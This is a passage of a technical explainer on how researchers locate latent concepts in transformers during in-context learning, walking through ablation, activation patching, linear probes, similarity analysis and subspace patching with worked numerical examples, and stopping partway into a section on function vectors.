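# Localised components that separate latent concepts in transformers during in-context learning

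## What a latent concept is and where a transformer could hold it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt contains a few pairs of inputs and outputs followed by one more input, and the model supplies the missing output. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2026) gives this example: "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The right continuation is Ottawa. Each pair consists of a city and the capital of its country, so the answer depends on Canada, but neither the word "Canada" nor an instruction to name capitals appears in the prompt.

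The country here is a latent concept, a variable that determines the right answer but is never stated in the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, disagree about how a model handles such a variable. Some think a few components compute it and keep it separate from other information. Others think that much of the network helps compute it, that it is mixed with unrelated information, or that the model reaches the answer without using the concept.

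(Some earlier work used the name "in-context learning" for a different quantity, the fall in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling that quantity the token-loss difference. The definition above concerns only learning from examples.)

### Two routes from Oshawa to Ottawa

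A model could link Oshawa directly to Ottawa. Some training documents presumably mention both cities, and enough of them could leave an association that makes "Ottawa" the likeliest capital after "Oshawa", without involving Canada. Or the model could go from Oshawa to Canada and then from Canada to Ottawa. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, write this two-step version as a composition of facts, $r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3$. Here $e_1$ is Oshawa, $r_1$ is "lies in the country of", $r_2$ is "has the capital" and $e_3$ is Ottawa. The unstated middle item, $r_1(e_1)$ = Canada, is the bridge entity.

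Both routes produce the same word, so a correct answer does not show which one the model took. They differ in how many associations the model must store. Suppose a model must handle 400 cities in 40 countries, and a prompt may call for either the capital or the telephone calling code. Direct links require 800 associations, one for each pairing of a city with an attribute. The two-step route requires 480, made up of 400 links from city to country and 80 from country to attribute. A third attribute would add 400 direct links but only 40 links in the two-step route. The routes also respond differently to edits. If Canada moved its capital and an engineer corrected that single fact, a model that goes through the country would give the new answer for every Canadian city, while a model with direct links would still answer Ottawa. Yang and colleagues raise this difficulty for attempts to edit facts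 one at a time.

A direct link is one kind of shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without computing the latent concept. Another is to average the outputs of similar inputs. In the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", also from Hong and colleagues, every output is the input plus 4, so the answer is 6. A model could work out the 4 and add it to 2. It could also get 6 by finding the inputs closest to 2, which are 1 and 3, and averaging their outputs, 5 and 7. If the last input were 50, averaging would fail, because the closest input is 5 and its output is 9, while the right answer is 54. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, class direct comparison between the query and the examples as a shortcut because it may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

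A model can use more than one route at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it reasons in two steps through Texas and also uses a shortcut.

### Which variable is hidden

The idea that a prompt's examples share a latent concept goes back at least to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their illustration is a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". In their theory a hidden concept lies behind every training document and controls which words tend to follow which. Short biographies, for instance, typically move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts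 such text well has to estimate the concept from the words so far, and the same skill then serves it on a prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

An ideal predictor averages the predictions under every candidate concept, weighting each by how probable the prompt makes that concept. As examples accumulate, the weight concentrates on the concept that generated them, provided that it differs enough from its rivals. The formula specifies the output but not how a network computes it, so a network could match that output closely without any component that holds the concept.

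The concept in this theory stays the same for the whole prompt. In the Oshawa example, it would be the relation between a city and the capital of its country. The bridge entity is the country itself, which changes from pair to pair (Australia, France, Canada). Both the relation and the country are latent concepts under the definition above, but a model could hold one without the other. For example, it might represent the relation but link Oshawa directly to Ottawa, without representing Canada.

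Holding a concept internally is also different from being able to state it. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) treats the concept as a function $c$ with outputs $y = c(x)$, and separates predicting the next $y$ from recovering $c$, which in its framework means writing $c$ out. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, might encode a variable that the model cannot put into words.

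### Where a variable could sit

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

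Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head reads from other token positions and adds a vector to the residual stream at the current one. An MLP block works on one position at a time, so it can transform what is already there but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, express what one layer does at one position as a plain sum. With $s$ for the residual stream, it comes to

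$$s_{\text{after}} = s_{\text{before}} + (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_K) + m$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_K$ are the vectors that the layer's $K$ heads add, and $m$ is the vector that its MLP block adds. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each candidate next token. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities.

An attention head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position it can attend to. It averages these vectors using its attention weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream. The attention weights determine where the head reads, separately from what information it copies. At the comma after "Oshawa", a head could place most of its weight on the city's name and copy only the information about its country. A deeper head or MLP block could combine that with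 the fact that earlier answers were capitals, and add a vector that raises the logit of "Ottawa".

Textbook descriptions hide the fact that head outputs simply add up. They stack the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\left[W^1, W^2, \dots\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W^i r^i$$

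Each head therefore makes a separate contribution, which an experimenter can record, delete or replace while leaving the other heads in the layer alone. Because each layer adds its outputs to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP block. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, the logit of "Ottawa" is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, so one can calculate each head's direct contribution to that logit.

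This additivity applies only to what the heads write to the residual stream. Later components respond nonlinearly to changes in that stream, so deleting a head in layer 10 can change the output of a head in layer 20, and deleting two heads together can do more or less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

Pythia 6.9B, an open model of moderate size, has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers. In many models, each head works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces (sets of directions within the stream) without disturbing each other. But by Elhage and colleagues' count, the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so components are likely to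 share some directions and mix some concepts.

Treating the head as the right unit to study is also an assumption. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's attention matrices into functional subcomponents and reports that none belongs exclusively to a single head. The paper treats this as suggestive, indirect evidence that some computations span multiple heads.

### Localised, disentangled, modular

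A concept is localised when a small, identifiable share of the model's heads, layers or directions carries it. We have to say which of these units we mean. For example, if several hundred heads write fragments of "Canada" into the same three directions of the residual stream, the concept is localised in directions but distributed over many heads.

A representation is disentangled when one concept in it can be read or changed without changing the others. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) finds no widely accepted definition of the term, and describes two properties that it often covers: each variable in the representation captures at most one factor, and each factor is captured by only one variable, which is called compactness. The first property is close to what "disentangled" means here, and compactness is close to "localised".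 *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) adds that a disentangled concept may occupy several dimensions, so it does not have to be a single direction.

Concepts in the world are correlated, which complicates the definition. Anyone who knows that the country is Canada can guess the continent and the official languages, so even a perfect code for the country carries information about them. Almudévar and Ortega deal with this by a conditional requirement. If $Z$ is the representation, $Y$ the concept it should capture and $\tilde{Y}$ all the other factors, they require

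$$I(Z; \tilde{Y} \mid Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Once the country is known, the vector should reveal nothing further. In particular, nobody should be able to tell from it whether the prompt called for a capital or a calling code.

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses "circuit" to mean the smallest part of a network's computation responsible for its behaviour on a given task. A modular circuit is a set of components with separate roles that pass intermediate results to one another. For the Oshawa prompt, one group of heads might write the country, and a deeper group might use the country and "capital" to produce Ottawa. If the circuit is modular, the heads that write the country should work equally well when the task is to give a calling code.

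A representation can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a single head might write one vector for "Canada, capital wanted" and an unrelated vector for "Canada, calling code wanted". The concept is localised, since it is in one head, but it is entangled, since replacing the vector to change the country may change the attribute too. Alternatively, 100 heads might each add a hundredth of the same "Canada" vector, along a direction nothing else uses. That code is disentangled but not localised, since removing any one head removes only a hundredth of the vector. A modular circuit need not have few parts either, since each of its stages could fill half the network.

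A representation can be both localised and disentangled but have no effect on the answer if no later component uses it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) therefore distinguishes heads that drive a model's answer from heads whose output stays similar for the same concept across prompt formats.

### Five views

The literature offers five main accounts of what happens between the examples and the answer.

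- A few heads carry the task: Yin and Steinhardt attribute in-context learning mainly to a small group of attention heads whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate.
- A few heads infer the hidden concept: Hong and colleagues argue, chiefly from Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 27B, that a sparse set of heads works out the bridge entity before deeper heads produce the answer.
- Numerical concepts form simple shapes: small transformers trained by the same group represent a hidden number, such as the amount to be added, as a position along a line or curve.
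- Many heads write to a shared subspace: on Xu and colleagues' account, attention heads in the early and middle layers together build a set of directions that later layers use for the prediction.
- The model uses shortcuts: it recalls associations or compares the query with the examples, possibilities that Yang and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues respectively examine, and never needs the latent concept.

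Several of these claims can be true at once. Heads that carry the task handle the relation, while heads that infer the country handle the bridge entity, so both could be parts of one circuit. Task-carrying heads are equally compatible with shortcuts, because they could supply "name a capital" while a direct link supplies Ottawa. The claim about shapes concerns how the values of a number are arranged in activation space, and it would hold regardless of how many heads produce that arrangement.

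The claim that a few heads infer the concept is harder to reconcile with the claim about a shared subspace. The two are compatible if the few heads write the country into directions that many other heads also use, but they conflict if the few heads are supposed to be sufficient, or if removing them should remove the model's ability. The claim that a model uses shortcuts conflicts with the claim that it infers the concept only when both concern the same model and the same kind of prompt. If both routes operate together, as Lindsey and colleagues report for the Dallas example, the disagreement is over how much each contributes to the answer.

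## How ablation, patching and probing test where a concept is computed

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head supplies "Canada" when a model completes the Oshawa prompt. That suspicion combines four claims that each need separate evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the head | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | One can read the country from the head's output | A linear probe that beats its control, or representational similarity analysis |
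| Sufficiency | Copying the head's output from a Canadian prompt into an Italian one turns the answer from Rome to Ottawa | Activation patching |
| Necessity | Without the head's output, the model stops answering Ottawa | Ablation, or patching in an output from another prompt |
| Use | In an ordinary run, later components get the country from this head | A causal effect, plus evidence that it follows the model's normal route |

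A head can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Its output may encode the country even though no later component uses that information (presence without use). The model may use the head, but another head may compensate when the first is removed (use without necessity). An experimenter may also change the answer through a route that the model never uses on its own (sufficiency without use).

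### Removing a component

Ablation tests necessity. The experimenter overwrites a component's output, lets the rest of the network run, and checks what happens to the answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the altered run as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $a$ the activation and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement. In zero ablation, $\tilde{a}$ is a vector of zeros. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over a set of prompts.

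Mean ablation and zero ablation remove different parts of a head's output. Suppose half the prompts concern Canada and half concern Italy, and a head outputs two numbers. The first is always 5, which later layers use as a signal to predict a place name. The second is +1 for Canada and −1 for Italy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, (5, 0), which removes the information about the country but keeps the 5, while zero ablation removes both. If accuracy collapses only under zero ablation, the model relies on the head's constant signal but not on its information about the country.

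Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In one of their examples, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt (resample ablation) preserves the positions, so the connection looks dispensable. It looks essential under zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero and so erases the positions.

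Zero ablation can also mislead because a head may never output zeros on real text. Later layers then receive an input unlike anything in training, which may itself cause the drop in performance. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to the model's usual activations, although the mean of many outputs may be a vector that no single prompt produces.

To measure the effect of removing a whole group of heads $G$, Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, uses the log-probabilities of the correct label $y_+$ and the wrong label $y_-$:

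$$R(x) = \log p(y_+ \mid x) - \log p(y_- \mid x), \qquad \delta_G = \mathbb{E}_x\left[R^{\text{without } G}(x) - R(x)\right]$$

A negative $\delta_G$ means that the group supported the correct answer. A value near zero can result from opposing effects within the group that cancel out. In Pythia 410M, on a task where a hidden rule labels pairs of numbers A or B, removing one group of heads changed $R$ by −0.25 and removing another changed it by +0.29. Removing both changed $R$ by almost nothing, so testing only the combined group would have missed both effects.

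Even a large loss of accuracy does not show what the ablated head contributed. The model would fail without either a head that signalled "name a capital" or one that tracked where the last example ended. Patching can narrow down the head's role because the experimenter chooses what differs between two prompts.

### Copying an activation between prompts

A basic patching experiment takes three runs:

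1. Run the model on a source prompt that ends in "Oshawa", and store the head's output at the final position.
2. Run it on a receiving prompt that ends in "Florence", where the right answer is Rome.
3. Run the receiving prompt again with the stored output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers continue.

If patching in a head's output changes the answer from Rome to Ottawa, that output was sufficient to redirect the answer. The head might have supplied either the country, Canada, or the finished answer, "Ottawa". In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues separate these possibilities by taking the source prompt from a different task, such as giving a country's telephone code. The source prompt's answer is then 1, Canada's code, which they convert to the type of answer needed for the receiving prompt, the capital. If the model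 now favours Ottawa, the patch has probably carried over the country and not a finished answer.

Patching can go in either direction, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call denoising and noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Denoising copies activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, and shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and shows which are necessary to maintain the answer.

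Denoising and noising can identify different components. Suppose a late head produces Ottawa only if one earlier head supplies Canada and another supplies "capital". If the corrupted prompt lacks both, restoring either earlier head alone doesn't recover the answer, so denoising misses both heads. Noising finds them, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If instead two heads each supply Canada and either is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising finds both.

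Opiełka and colleagues rank heads by a patching score called the causal indirect effect. In their corrupted prompts for antonyms, the examples pair unrelated words, such as "house" with "cold", so they no longer demonstrate a relation. For each head $a$, Opiełka and colleagues insert $\bar{a}$, its average output over intact prompts, and record the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

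$$\text{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\tilde{p}$ is the corrupted prompt. If the insertion raises the probability of "dirty" as the antonym of "clean" from 0.02 to 0.10, the effect is 0.08. Averaging over prompts and datasets gives the average indirect effect.

Because $\bar{a}$ is an average over prompts with different final words, it keeps the relation those prompts share and blurs what varies. A head that supplies Canada in one prompt and Italy in the next could therefore score close to zero even if every answer depended on it. The causal indirect effect is a good way to look for heads that carry the relation, but patches from individual prompts, like those of Hong and colleagues, are better for finding heads that carry the bridge entity.

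### Scoring a patch

Let $D$ be the logit of the receiving prompt's own answer minus the logit of the answer that the source prompt should induce. With Florence as the receiving prompt, $D$ is the logit of Rome minus the logit of Ottawa. Hong and colleagues average $D$ over many prompts, with and without the patch, and compute the logit-difference variation:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{D_{\text{norm}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{norm}}}$$

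If $D$ is 4 in the normal run and −1 after patching, the result is (4 − (−1)) / 4 = 1.25. A value of 0 means the patch did not change $D$. At 1 the two answers are tied, and above 1 the model ranks Ottawa above Rome.

Scores on this scale can exceed 1. If the source prompt has a difference of −4, replacing every activation that matters would give a score of 2. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a different scale, on which 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is the full effect of the source prompt. The patch that scores 1.25 on the first scale covers 5 of the 8 units between 4 and −4, so it scores 0.625 on the second. A "125%" effect in one study and a "62.5%" effect in another can therefore describe the same result.

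An average above 1 also does not mean that the preference flipped on every prompt. Suppose $D$ starts at 4 on two prompts, and patching takes it to −6 on one and 2 on the other. The average after patching is −2 and the score is 1.5, but the preference flipped on only one prompt. The order of the arithmetic also matters. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first.

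A patch can even score well by lowering the original answer's logit without raising the new answer's. Suppose the logit of Rome falls from 14 to 9 while the logit of Ottawa stays at 10. The difference goes from 4 to −1 and the score is again 1.25, although another word may now have the highest logit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the logits of the individual answers. Hong and colleagues address it by also recording the induced answer's rank among all candidate tokens.

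### Choices that change which heads appear

The corrupted prompt determines what patching can detect. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several source prompts. One that names the Louvre traces the landmark, one in Italian traces the language, and a pair that differs only in "the city of" and "the country of" traces which attribute the model recalls. In the Oshawa prompt, changing the last city traces the country, and replacing the capitals in the examples with calling codes traces the relation. Neither experiment will detect a head that always signals "answer with a place name" if the outputs for both prompts are place names.

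Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit for this task by hand, including three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the two names in the first clause.

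The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Researchers can replace a name with another name or add random noise to the vector that represents it. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the middle-layer peak for factual recall was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in training. On clean sentences, the three copying heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they place 0.26 on one of the two names and 0.21 on the other.

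Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. In one of these experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and a head counted as harmful only if the drop was at least about 0.027. The experiment detected both known harmful heads with logit difference but only one with probability. The causal indirect effect is also a change in probability on a corrupted prompt, so it can probably miss harmful heads for the same reason.

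Miller and colleagues tested how the choice of ablation method affects the score of the hand-mapped circuit for this task. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the logit difference survived. The original evaluation gave 87%. Other reasonable variants gave results above 100% or below 0%, depending on whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, replaced activations with averages or with activations from other prompts, and treated all token positions alike. Two studies that name different heads for the same task may therefore have measured different things.

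### Reading a concept from activations

A linear probe tests presence. The experimenter collects activations $h$ from many prompts, labels each with the concept, and fits a linear classifier:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

When the probe predicts the country, $A$ has one row per country, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts the right country for most prompts, the activations appear to contain information about the country.

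But a probe can learn the task by itself. The activation after "Oshawa" almost certainly identifies the city, and a probe with enough parameters could memorise that this city belongs to Canada. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this capacity to memorise by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%) but learned 92.8% of the random labels, for a selectivity of only 4.5.

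Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to hold a concept. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorise.

For countries, the matching control would assign each city to a random country. Testing the probe on cities it did not see in training is a further safeguard, because the probe can place a new city in Canada only if that city's activation shares something with those of other Canadian cities.

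For a concept with numerical values, such as the amount to be added, researchers can compare errors instead of accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) defines the probe error reduction as

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If a probe's estimate of the added number is off by 0.5 on average, and by 2.5 when the experimenter shuffles the numbers among the prompts, the relative reduction in error is 0.8.

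A control is useful only if it preserves the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning restore the right answer when patched in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

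*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a positive result, but does not prove the concept is absent.

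### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also tests whether a concept is present in a head's output, but without training a probe. It measures whether the concept organises the output as a whole. Opiełka and colleagues take a head's output for each prompt and build a matrix of the cosine similarities between every pair of outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They then build a second matrix, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is Spearman's correlation between the two matrices, which compares the entries by rank rather than size.

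Four prompts are enough to show the calculation. Two demonstrate antonyms and two demonstrate translation, with one open-ended and one multiple-choice prompt for each task.

| Pair of prompts | Similarity of head outputs | Same concept | Same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Translation open, translation choice | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym open, translation open | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
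| Antonym choice, translation choice | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym open, translation choice | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Antonym choice, translation open | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The similarities have a correlation of 0.83 with the "same concept" column, which is the highest possible here because that column has so many ties, and 0 with the "same format" column. This head therefore separates prompts by concept and not by format.

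Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and probes can give different results for the same attention head. If the head's output mostly encodes format and the concept occupies only one low-variance direction, a probe may decode the concept perfectly while the RSA score stays low. A high RSA score is therefore stronger evidence than high probe accuracy that the concept dominates the output, but a low score does not show that the concept is absent. Neither method shows that the model uses the concept.

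### Patching part of an activation

To test a claim about a subspace, the experimenter replaces only the part of an activation that lies within it. If $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{receiving}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{receiving}})$$

For a single direction with unit vector $v$, $P$ is $vv^{\top}$. Replacing $P$ with $I - P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, patches the complement, which is everything outside the subspace. If the subspace carries the concept, patching it should restore the answer and patching its complement should not. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in Llama 3 8B, where patching the subspace restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy and patching the complement restored none.

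Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the subspace. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Canada and −1 for Italy, but no later component uses it. The second would raise the logit of Ottawa if it were positive, but it is 0 in every normal run. Patching the first coordinate from a Canadian prompt into an Italian one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect. Patching the second also has no effect, because it is 0 in both prompts.

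Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model answers Ottawa. The patch has used a difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer, to change the second coordinate, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The patch redirects the answer but doesn't show where the model normally gets the country.

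Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, again with the sentences about John and Mary. They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find a direction that, when patched, would make the model act as though the two names had swapped places. In the MLP block of layer 8, patching the best direction achieved 46.7% of the change needed to make the two names equally likely. Patching the whole block achieved −8%, a slight change the wrong way. The matrix that carries this block's 3,072 internal activations to the 768-dimensional residual stream maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the same check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

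Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about distributed representations. They add that the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

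Wu and colleagues add that the check can reject a sound explanation. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so it returns x. The third unit evidently carries the signal. But when they removed the part of that unit's direction that has no effect on the output, a patch from x = 5 into x = 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. This happened because they did not rescale the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1, which a patch along a single direction requires. With rescaling, the patch gives 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes the rescaled check, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the toy network cannot settle the dispute.

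The groups agree more than the word "illusion" suggests, because both sets of results place the information about name order in the residual stream and not in that MLP block. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the expected answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP activations.

### Controls

Patching the whole activation exposes the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, but patching only the complement of the subspace does not. In the two-coordinate example, patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect. Patching the complement of the diagonal gives (−1, 0) + (1, −1) = (0, −1), which pushes the model away from Ottawa, so the diagonal passes the test. It is a warning sign when patching a subspace redirects the answer but patching the whole component that contains it does not,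 as in GPT-2's layer 8. The problem mainly concerns claims about subspaces, because copying a head's entire output, as Hong and colleagues do, cannot split that output in this way.

Another control compares the chosen subspace with others of the same dimension, or matched rank. Tang and colleagues' subspace has 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. They report that random subspaces of that size were largely ineffective, but this is a weak test because a random 70-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only 70/4,096, or 1.7%, of the squared difference between two activations, so patching it hardly changes anything. They also tested a subspace of the same size fitted to a different task, which is a more demanding control, and it was largely ineffective too.

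A control for ablating selected attention heads is to remove the same number at random. If removing 20 selected heads lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing 20 random ones lowers it by 25, the selected heads matter little more than random ones. The random heads should come from similar layers, since damage to an early layer can disrupt all the layers after it.

Testing on held-out prompts guards against chance results, since anyone who scores 1,024 heads on a small sample and keeps the best 20 will keep some that did well by chance. Wang therefore screened heads on 192 prompts, assigned their roles on 200 pairs of prompts, and tested those fixed roles on 500 new prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that learned directions also need held-out tests. They object that in a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it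 on that same pair.

More than one set of components can pass the same held-out tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for the connections behind a simple copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches on the same kind of input returned different sets of connections, or circuits, that did the same job. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared across most input conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

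## The view that a few attention heads carry the task

On this view, a small group of attention heads, perhaps 20 of the 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B, turns the examples in a prompt into a signal such as "name the capital", which the rest of the network then uses. The first heads proposed for this role were ones that copy text.

### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the logit of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first head records at each position which token came just before it. The second, which is the induction head, attends to the position whose record matches the current token and raises the logit of the token there.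 The paper identifies induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge from training doesn't help.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that induction heads formed abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4. One-layer models, which cannot build a circuit that needs two heads in sequence, never showed much of this improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the effect. They ran no such ablations on their full-scale models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

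Literal copying cannot complete the Oshawa prompt, because a head that copies what followed an earlier comma would promote "Canberra" or "Paris". Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models match on similarity instead of identity, and give an example from a 13-billion-parameter model. Each line of the prompt pairs two words with a number, as in "June grape: 1" or "purple frog: 2". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One induction head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The hidden category affected where the head attended, but the head could still copy the answer from the prompt, whereas the Oshawa prompt does not contain "Ottawa".

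### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that works when there is nothing to copy. They averaged the residual stream of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at the last token of many antonym prompts. They then added this average to the stream while the model read a single new word with no examples. Adding it at layer 12 made GPT-J produce the word's antonym 24.3% of the time.

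They scored each head by its causal indirect effect, a measure that Opiełka and colleagues later adopted, to find which heads supply the signal. They corrupted the prompts by shuffling the outputs, for example "Australia, Paris. France, Canberra." The shuffled prompt still shows that the outputs are capitals, so a head that signals only "answer with a capital" should score low. The measure therefore favours heads that convey how inputs map to outputs.

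GPT-J has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the highest average effect across tasks, most of them in the early-middle layers, and summed their average outputs for a task $t$:

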